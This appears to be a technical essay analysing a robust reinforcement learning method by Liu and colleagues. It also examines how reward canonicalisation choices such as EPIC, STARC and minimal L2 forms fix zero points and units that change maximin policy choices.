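Liu and colleagues report average gains of 17.6% with entropy and 39.0% with KL. They calculate these gains from raw returns averaged across tasks, so tasks with larger returns count more. HalfCheetah and Adroit Pen account for more than two-thirds of the KL gain. Averaging the eight percentage gains instead gives 18.0% with entropy and 33.7% with KL. The improvement is consistent either way, but the returns are calculated under the original reward, so they do not measure worst-case performance.

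A further test trained walking robots on a corrupted reward and scored them on the original. During training, the researchers added a random bonus to every step whose reward was zero or negative, so that moving backwards could pay. With an average bonus of 3, the entropy version gave these returns:

| Reward used in training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected | 1,187 | −260 | −314 | 379 |
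| Projection matched to Ω* | 2,288 | −188 | −138 | 446 |
| L2 projection | 1,492 | −199 | −145 | 474 |
| Random potential | 1,252 | −226 | −362 | 338 |

The matched projection clearly outperforms the L2 projection only in Hopper. In Walker2d, their confidence intervals overlap (−188 ± 9 and −199 ± 9). Every return in Walker2d is also negative, compared with more than 2,800 without the corruption, so the projection reduced the damage but the robot still does not walk well.

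Liu and colleagues then gradually added back the shaping term that their method had removed in Walker2d. The return was −188 with none of the term restored, and fell to −197, −207, −252 and −260 as they restored a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of it. They conclude that the gain comes from removing redundant shaping and not from an arbitrary change to the reward.

### The unit-square example

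We can check the theorem on the example Liu and colleagues use to introduce the method. An agent in state s1 chooses between two actions, both of which lead to s2, where the task ends. Their rewards, r1 and r2, can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the uncertainty set is a square. Shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, so all points on a diagonal line where Δ = r1 − r2 is constant are equivalent. Liu and colleagues draw two ways of collapsing the square to a line. One fixes the second reward at 0, giving (Δ, 0), and the other centres the rewards, giving (Δ/2, −Δ/2).

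Let p be the probability of the first action. Its return under a candidate is p·r1 + (1 − p)·r2.

| Candidates | Return | Worst case | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | p·r1 + (1 − p)·r2 | 0 | Any policy |
| Second reward fixed at 0 | p·Δ | −p | Second action only |
| Centred | (p − 1/2)·Δ | Minus the distance from p to 1/2 | Even mixture only |

In the original square, the adversary picks (0, 0) and every policy returns 0, so all policies tie under maximin. Fixing the second reward at 0 makes the second action the only maximin choice, because it then returns 0 under every candidate and any use of the first action risks a loss. Centring makes the even mixture the only maximin choice, because it returns 0 under every candidate and any other mixture risks a loss. The projections therefore change both the worst-case value and the policy, and they lead to different policies.

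The theorem fails here for every choice of representative. The rewards (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to the same class, but every policy has a return of 0 under the first and 1 under the second, so no single representative can give both returns.

The discrepancy can be much larger with the KL set. Suppose a candidate raises the second action's reward by a million from the earlier base reward of (1.1, 0.8). The KL constraint allows this because it limits only reductions, and the raw worst case is unaffected because no policy's return falls. After centring, though, the candidate gives the first action about −500,000 and the second about +500,000. A similar candidate that raises the first action's reward does the reverse. Since these increases can be arbitrarily large, every policy except the even mixture has a worst case of minus infinity, so maximin chooses the even mixture whatever the base reward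 is.

### The starting-state convention

The theorem's proof assumes that a reward and its projection give every policy the same return. But shaping shifts all returns by −E[Φ(s0)], as the telescoping sum shows. Liu and colleagues state this shift and then set it to zero by convention. They argue that one can always add a common starting state with zero potential.

That does make the theorem true. Suppose a new state leads to s1 with a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9. To turn (1, 1) into (0, 0) at s1, we need a potential of 1 there. Shaping then adds 0.9·1 − 0 = 0.9 to the new first step. The return from the new state is 0.9 both before shaping (0.9 × 1) and after it (0.9 + 0), because shaping has moved the offset to the first step.

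But the square of candidates no longer reduces to a line. With the second reward fixed at 0, a candidate (r1, r2) becomes a first-step reward of 0.9·r2 followed by (Δ, 0). The adversary still chooses two numbers, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) still have different representatives. Every policy's worst case is still 0, so maximin ranks all policies equally. The convention preserves the value by no longer treating rewards with different offsets as equivalent.

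The convention imposes only one condition on the potential, so a larger task, such as a grid with 400 cells, still allows up to 399 independent ways of shaping a reward without changing any return. Removing these shrinks the candidate set without changing the maximin choice. Shaping in the one remaining direction moves the zero point and can change that choice. The theorem gives no method for choosing the zero point, because it assumes that every candidate already has the right one.

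Some of the paper's other results do not follow the convention. For a problem with one state and several actions, Liu and colleagues count adding a constant to every reward as shaping, and conclude that projection removes one dimension. If that state's potential were fixed at zero, projection would remove none. Their proof of the entropy and KL formula also has the adversary use its leftover budget to lower every reward by a constant, which produces the −ε. That step works only because such a shift changes returns.

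Projecting each class onto its lowest-return member within the uncertainty set shrinks the square to a line and keeps the worst case. This member is the same for every policy, because shaping shifts all policies' returns equally. In the square, the representatives are (Δ, 0) when Δ is positive and (0, −Δ) when it is negative. These points trace the bottom and left edges. The worst case is still 0 for every policy.

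However, these representatives depend on the set as well as the reward. If both rewards must be at least 0.2, the class containing (0, 0) and (1, 1) gets the representative (0.2, 0.2) instead of (0, 0), although no reward has changed. The method also keeps the raw candidates' zero points, including any from earlier shaping.

### What could explain the gains

On the eight main tasks, the standard method replaces the adversary's inner search with an entropy or KL term. No adversary runs, so an adversary's wasted effort cannot explain the results. The projected method uses the same term and changes only the reward, by shaping, so both methods have the same best policy, with or without the starting-state convention. If PPO found that policy in both cases, the returns in the table would match.

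The gains must therefore come mainly from how well PPO learns within a limited number of steps. The return in HalfCheetah doubled, which suggests that the standard run was far from its optimum. The experiment that added the shaping back also fits this explanation, because all five versions of the reward rank policies identically. The fall from −188 to −260 therefore shows that shaping affects learning, not that the uncertainty set has improved. Shaping can hurt as well as help, and *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* reports settings where it often significantly impairs performance.

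*Reward Centering* (2024) shows that even subtracting a constant, the average reward, from the reward at every step can make common discounted methods perform much better on tasks that never end. An average reward of 3 with γ = 0.99 adds about 300 to the value of every state, and a network has to learn this offset before it can represent the smaller differences between states. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centring improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested, with average gains of 9% to 158% on simulated robot tasks. Centring is a form of shaping in tasks that never end, so the projection could be having a similar effect.

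The loss that Liu and colleagues print for fitting the potential makes this more plausible. It estimates the discrepancy by sampling several actions in each state, but uses the next state the agent reached for all of them. The shaping term is then the same for every sampled action, so it comes out of the logarithm and telescopes along the trajectory. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain, and the last has little effect after a long episode. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the first state's potential far below zero. A penalty of 0.001·Φ(s0)² is meant to keep that potential near zero, but in the entropy version, if we ignore the small penalty on the network's weights, the two terms balance at Φ(s0) = −500.

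A network trained this way for a short time might learn a similar negative potential in every state. With γ = 0.99, a potential of −200 everywhere would subtract 2 from every reward, which is a crude form of centring. However, the code may differ from the printed formula. The number of sampled actions cannot affect the potential under that formula, yet Liu and colleagues found that the method did worse than the standard one in Hopper with only four samples and improved with more. They did not compare the projection with plain reward centring, a comparison that would help to settle the question.

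Early termination may also affect the results. Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid normally end an episode when the robot falls. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the potential is zero in these terminal states, and the published loss has no term that makes it zero. The two methods might therefore have different optimal policies in these tasks.

In MiniGrid, the adversary's search could affect the results. For perturbations with length at most ε, the worst-case return is J(π) minus ε times the length of the occupancy measure, and the adversary achieves it by perturbing the reward in the direction opposite to the occupancy measure. If the potential is zero at the start, this perturbation has no shaping component, so the standard and projected problems have the same solution. A better result from the projected version would then mean that the standard adversary's search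 was noisy or incomplete, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

If the projection instead removed every shaping direction, including the one that shifts returns, the two versions would be solving different problems. The description of the experiment allows either reading, because it suggests a zero potential at the start but defines the projection as removing all shaping. In the unit-square task, the adversary lowers the return of an even mixture fastest by reducing both rewards equally, which is pure shaping. Removing that move without changing the budget weakens the adversary and so raises the worst-case return. Scoring both final policies with the same exact worst-case formula would show whether the projection produced a better policy or only a weaker adversary.

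## What the canonical forms share and what each fixes

Maximin needs a zero point and a unit for every candidate reward. The table lists what each method supplies. Value-adjusted levelling (VAL) and the minimal L2 form are the two STARC canonicalisations.

| Method | Zero point | Unit | Keeps the order of policies? | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Return in an imaginary world of random jumps | Standard deviation over the coverage distribution | Yes, in tasks that never end | State, action and coverage distributions |
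| DARD | No single one | Standard deviation over the coverage distribution | No | Model of the dynamics, action and coverage distributions |
| SRRD | A single one only if its two potentials differ by a constant | Standard deviation over the sample | Under the same condition, in tasks that never end | Which transitions the sample contains |
| VAL | Return of the reference policy | Any norm | Yes | Dynamics, reference policy, norm |
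| Minimal L2 form | Return of a policy or of a signed mixture of policies | Any norm | Yes | Dynamics, list of states and actions, norm |
| Inverse reward design | Initial state, training features or log-normaliser | None | Yes, if the minimum is per trajectory | Choice of offset |
| Shaping-aware projection | Whatever the candidates came with | None | Yes, if the potential is zero wherever episodes end | The uncertainty set's measure of discrepancy |

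EPIC, DARD and SRRD use their output to compute a correlation, which is unaffected by the zero point, so these methods did not require a sensible zero.

### One vector behind the zero point

A STARC canonicalisation function c is linear and removes only shaping and redistribution. The three conditions on c restrict the zero point to returns of policies, or weighted combinations of such returns. The proof uses lemmas from the appendices of Skalse and colleagues, who use them to bound regret.

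The proof uses affine hulls. The affine hull of a set of points contains every weighted sum of them in which the weights add up to 1. The weights can be negative, so the affine hull of two points is the whole line through them, not only the segment between them.

1. Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and redistribution changes no return. The return of π under R minus its return under c(R) is therefore a number z(R) that does not depend on π.
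2. Both returns are linear in R, because c is linear, so z is linear as well. Every linear function of a vector is the inner product of that vector with some fixed vector. Call the fixed vector κ. The return of π under c(R) is then J(π) − κ·R.
3. Take any reward K that gives every policy the same return k. K ranks all policies as equal, and so does the reward that is zero everywhere. By the equivalence theorem of Skalse and Abate, the two differ only by shaping and redistribution, so they have the same canonical form, which is zero because c is linear. Every policy then has a return of 0 under c(K), which means that k − κ·K = 0.
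4. Each such K gives a linear equation, d·K = k, that every occupancy measure d satisfies. By step 3, κ satisfies it too. The affine hull of the occupancy measures consists of exactly the points that satisfy all these equations, so κ lies in it.

The zero point is therefore

κ·R = w1·J(π1) + w2·J(π2) + …, with weights that add up to 1.

If no weight has to be negative, κ is the occupancy measure of some policy, because any mixture of policies has the same occupancy measure as some single policy. In VAL, for example, κ is the occupancy measure of the reference policy. If some weight has to be negative, the zero is the return of a signed mixture, which no agent can carry out.

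The three conditions do not narrow κ any further. In a task that never ends, a designer can start with VAL, pick any point κ in the hull, and add (1 − γ)(J(π0) − κ·R) to the canonical reward on every step. The result still meets the conditions, and its zero point is κ·R. In the random environments where Skalse and colleagues tested STARC, with 32 states and 4 actions, the hull has 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions, so the designer chooses 96 numbers to specify κ.

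Skalse and colleagues suggest a change of this kind themselves. To estimate a distance with a Pearson correlation, they subtract from each canonical reward its mean over a distribution of transitions, and they note that the result is still a canonicalisation function. If the distribution matches the discounted visits of some policy π1, the subtraction moves the zero of both VAL and EPIC to J(π1), and the designer's choice of reference policy no longer matters.

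### Zeros that fall outside the hull

Every point in the hull satisfies the same equations as a real occupancy measure. Departures from each state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals, so shaping cancels. Visits to each state-action pair divide among next states according to the transition probabilities, so redistribution cancels. A point in the hull can fail to be a real occupancy measure only by having negative visit counts.

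EPIC's imaginary world starts where the real one does, so its occupancy measure satisfies the rule about departures and EPIC removes shaping. The measure does not satisfy the rule about next states, so EPIC does not remove redistribution. DARD has no κ because it subtracts different amounts from different policies, which can reverse their order.

The projection of Liu and colleagues sets the potential to zero in the starting state, so it leaves every return unchanged and its κ is the zero vector. That vector is not in the hull, because the counts in an occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), not 0.

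Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several offsets in inverse reward design, including one based on training features. This offset is linear in the reward, but its κ is an occupancy measure from the training map rather than the map where the robot will act. If the robot starts in different states on the two maps, shaping can shift its return on each by a different amount, in which case subtracting the training return does not remove the shaping. A designer can avoid this by running the reference policy on the map where the robot will act, provided it is safe to run there or a simulator exists.

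The log-normaliser offset has no κ because it is not linear. The same is true of setting the zero at the best or worst achievable return. A canonicalisation function has to satisfy c(−R) = −c(R), but negating a reward turns its best policy into its worst, so the zero would move from one end of the range of returns to the other. Such zeros fall outside the STARC definition, but they can still be useful for maximin.

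When maximin takes the minimum over whole policies, a designer can set the zero using only the number κ·R, without computing c(R). For VAL, κ·R is the reference policy's average return over some trial runs, scored with each candidate. This answers part of an objection to computing value functions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* argues that computing them can take about as much work as learning a policy, which would remove the reason to compare rewards directly. Someone who applies maximin is going to train a policy anyway, and setting the zero takes one average per candidate instead of a value for every state. Setting the unit may still take a lot of computation, because an L2 norm needs the canonical reward itself and the range of returns needs a best and a worst policy for each candidate.

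### The zero point of the smallest form

In the minimal L2 form, κ has a simple geometric meaning. Let V be the set of directions within the hull, that is, all multiples of differences between its points. The minimal form is the projection of R onto V, so it drops the part of R at right angles to V.

A policy's occupancy measure d splits in the same way, into a part d_V in V and a part perpendicular to V. The return under the minimal form is the inner product of d with the part of R in V, which equals d_V·R. So κ is d − d_V, the part of d perpendicular to V, and it is the same for every policy. The perpendicular from the origin to the hull meets the hull at κ, so κ is the hull's closest point to the origin.

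The nearest point need not correspond to a policy. In the earlier example with a zero of 1.80, an agent in s0 goes to the end state either directly or through s1, and the only reward is 1 for choosing s1. The nearest point is 1.80 times the occupancy measure of the route through s1 minus 0.80 times that of the direct route, with actions split evenly in the later states. This amounts to choosing s1 with probability 1.80. The sum of squared visit counts is smallest when visits are spread evenly, but on the direct route nine of every ten discounted visits are to the end state. Going through s1 reduces that share, and the sum keeps falling past a probability of 1 until the probability reaches 1.80.

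Skalse and colleagues recommend minimal forms because they lead to tighter regret bounds. They also prove that a unique minimal form exists for any weighted L2 norm, and a suitable weighting corrects where the zero falls. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from the reward at every step is shaping, so the minimal form must have a weighted mean of zero. Otherwise, subtracting the mean would make it smaller. If the squared entries are weighted by the discounted visits of a policy π0 that takes every action with some probability, the weighted mean is proportional to the return of π0, so π0 has a return of zero under the canonical form. In the example, weighting by the random policy's visits moves the zero from 1.80 to 0.5.

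### Opposed rewards return the reference policy

Suppose κ is the occupancy measure of a policy π0, and the uncertainty set contains, for each candidate reward, an opposite reward that ranks all policies in reverse. A policy that scores above 0 under one reward in a pair scores below 0 under the other, so no policy has a worst case above 0. The policy π0 scores 0 under every candidate, so it is a maximin choice with a value of 0. The only other maximin policies are those that also score 0 under every candidate. The choice of unit doesn't affect this result, because dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

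It is enough that some weighted average of the canonical rewards is zero, even if no two are exact opposites, because the lowest of several scores cannot be above zero when their weighted average is zero. For example, with three actions and three candidate rewards that each give 1 for a different action, the average is zero once returns are measured from the uniform policy, which picks every action equally often. Maximin then plays each action a third of the time. The centred version of the unit-square example gave an even mixture for the same reason.

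When the designer's uncertainty is symmetric, maximin returns π0, the reference policy the designer chose. That may be what the designer wants if π0 is a well-tested controller and the candidate rewards conflict on everything else. But if π0 is the uniform policy, chosen because its value is easy to estimate, maximin returns a policy that acts at random.

When κ is not a real policy, the minimal form can even settle a perfectly balanced disagreement in favour of one side. In the example with s1, suppose the candidates are R, which gives 1 for choosing s1, and −R. An agent that chooses s1 with probability p scores p − 1.80 under R and 1.80 − p under −R, before dividing by a unit that is the same for both. R is the worst case for every p, so maximin always chooses s1, with a value of −0.80. If the zero were at the random policy's return, maximin would choose s1 half the time. The difference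 has to do with how long the agent spends in the end state, although neither R nor −R rewards or penalises time there.

### Counting actions and states

If the zero is set at the uniform policy's return, the maximin choice depends on how the actions are listed. Let R1 give 1 for action a and 0 for b, and let R2 do the reverse. Maximin then plays each action half the time. Now add an action a′ that does exactly what a does. The uniform policy plays a or a′ two-thirds of the time, so its return is 2/3 under R1 and 1/3 under R2. If q is the total probability of a and a′, a policy scores q − 2/3 under R1 and 2/3 − q under R2, and maximin sets q to 2/3. Listing the same action twice has raised its probability from 1/2 to 2/3 without changing what the agent can do or how much anyone values it.

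Continuous actions have the same problem, and there may be no obvious list of actions to start from. Suppose a robot chooses a speed between 1 and 10 metres per second, and the candidates are a reward proportional to speed and the negative of that reward. A uniform choice of speed averages 5.5 metres per second. If the engineer has instead programmed the action as seconds per metre, between 0.1 and 1, a uniform choice averages about 2.6 metres per second. Maximin matches whichever average applies. This problem arises in practice, since Skalse and colleagues used the uniform policy for the simulated arm in Reacher, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* requires only that the action distribution cover the possible actions densely.

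The minimal L2 form also depends on how the designer lists the states. Suppose the agent chooses once between two rooms, x and y, and stays in its room forever. One candidate reward function rewards time in x and the other rewards time in y. Every state has two actions, and the choice is symmetrical, so maximin under the minimal form picks each room half the time. Then the designer adds a lamp to the description of room y, which is on or off with equal probability when the agent arrives and never changes. Room y is now two states, each with half the visits, which halves the sum of squared visits for going there. This shifts the point nearest the origin, and maximin now picks y two-thirds of the time. Under VAL with a uniform policy, maximin still picks each room half the time, because adding the lamp does not change how often that policy enters y.

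Neither change affects a reference policy defined by what it does. If the robot's current controller takes action a half the time, it still does so after someone adds a second button. The demonstrator in Bayesian robust optimisation and the policy that produced the data in reinforcement learning from human feedback share this advantage. The uniform policy lacks it because its definition refers to the designer's list.

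### The norm changes the answer

Suppose there are 100 actions and the task ends after one step. R1 gives 1 for action a and 0 for everything else. R2 gives 1 for each of 50 other actions and 0 for the rest. The zero point is the uniform policy's return, which is 0.01 under R1 and 0.5 under R2.

A sensible policy plays a with probability p and puts the rest on the 50 actions that R2 rewards, since the other 49 earn nothing under either reward. With units n1 for R1 and n2 for R2, the policy's scores are (p − 0.01)/n1 and (0.5 − p)/n2. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the maximin policy is the one that makes them equal.

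| Norm | Unit for R1, R2 | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | 0.99, 0.5 | 0.336 |
| Range of returns | 1, 1 | 0.255 |
| L2 | 0.995, 5 | 0.091 |
| L1 (sum of absolute values) | 1.98, 50 | 0.029 |

All four norms give STARC metrics with the same kind of regret guarantee, but the probability of a is almost twelve times as high under the largest-entry norm as under L1. The L2 and L1 units grow with the number of actions on which a reward differs from its average. Dividing by a large unit shrinks the scores under R2, so maximin gives more probability to the actions R2 rewards.

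Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC metrics agree up to constant factors, but these factors allow such differences. For a centred reward over 100 actions with a range of 1, the L2 norm can be anywhere from 0.71 (one action at 0.5, one at −0.5 and the rest at 0) to 5 (half at 0.5 and half at −0.5). Switching from the range to the L2 norm can therefore change the relative weight of two candidates by a factor of seven. With 1,000 actions, the factor is 22.

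Experiments on regret do not settle the choice of norm either, because they measure how well a distance between two rewards predicts the loss from confusing them. In maximin, the unit determines how much of a gain under one candidate makes up for a loss under another, and nobody has tested norms for that purpose. In the regret experiments, L1 was the best unweighted norm for VAL in the random environments. A poor choice of norm can make a distance almost useless for predicting regret. EPIC's correlation with regret fell to 0.052 when Skalse and colleagues normalised with one version of the largest-entry norm and measured distance with another. But a designer who picked L1 for its correlation would play *a* 2.9% of the time in this example, for a reason unrelated to how much *a* matters.

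The range of returns has the clearest meaning of the four. It doesn't change when someone duplicates an action, and a score of 0.2 means a fifth of the distance between the worst and best policies. But it depends on policies nobody would follow. Suppose the reference policy plays action c, worth 0 under both candidates, while R1 gives 1 for a and R2 gives 1 for b. Maximin plays a and b with probability 1/2 each. If we add an action worth −99 under R2 and 0 under R1, the range for R2 rises from 1 to 100 and the probability of a drops from 1/2 to 1/101, even though no sensible policy uses the new action.

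Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret over the candidate rewards is smallest. It requires no zero point, because regret is the difference between two returns under the same reward. It still requires a unit, because doubling a reward doubles every regret under it.

### How principled is the result?

The best argument for canonical forms is that they make the choice consistent. One vector κ and one norm replace the 2(n − 1) arbitrary numbers in a set of n raw candidates, and they also apply to any candidate added later. Two people who write the same preferences in different ways will get the same policy if they use the same κ and norm. The designer can also state and defend κ and the norm, which is hard to do for an offset in the final layer of a reward model.

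The regret guarantees also carry over to maximin, though not when it uses raw rewards. As in the short proof of soundness, the unit is the range and the distance is the largest difference in normalised returns. If each candidate in the set is within a distance δ of the reward it was supposed to be, every policy's worst-case score is off by at most δ. A policy that is best for the mistaken set can therefore fall short of the true maximin value by at most 2δ, once for its own score and once for the score of the policy it displaced. If δ is 0.05, the shortfall is at most a tenth of a range.

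This stability holds for any κ in the hull, however, so it cannot help to choose one. The regret proof in Skalse and colleagues shows why. They write the return under the canonical reward as J(π) + B, and B cancels when they subtract one policy's return from another's. Regret compares two policies under one reward, so a guarantee about regret doesn't depend on the zero point. The zero point does matter for maximin, which compares one policy's returns under several rewards. Skalse and colleagues say that the best choice of canonicalisation, norm and metric may depend on how easy they are to compute and to work with in theory, and on how well they track regret. These criteria are sensible for measuring distance, but they don't include whether a return of zero under one candidate is as good as a return of zero under another.

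That last question is about values. Setting the zero at π0 treats π0 as equally good under every candidate, and maximin then chooses a policy that is no worse than π0 under any of them. A company might reasonably choose its current system as π0, on the grounds that no customer should end up worse off than today, but a customer whom that system serves badly could reasonably object. Choosing the norm involves a similar judgement, because the norm fixes how large a gain under one candidate counts as equal to a given gain under another. Mathematics can rule out some choices, such as a zero that no policy can reach or a norm that changes when someone adds a duplicate button, but many choices remain, and they can lead to very different policies.

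A designer could try to get the unit from behaviour as well. Suppose some policy π1 has a higher value than π0 under every candidate reward. Setting π0 at 0 and π1 at 1 under each candidate fixes both the zero and the unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for the Celsius scale. This needs only two sets of trial runs, and adding duplicate actions or actions that both policies avoid doesn't change the result.

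In the example with 100 actions, let π0 play one of the 49 actions that neither candidate rewards, and let π1 play a with probability q and otherwise one of the 50 actions that R2 rewards. The units are then q and 1 − q. Maximin sets p/q equal to (1 − p)/(1 − q), which gives p = q, so it returns π1, the compromise the designer named when choosing the scale.
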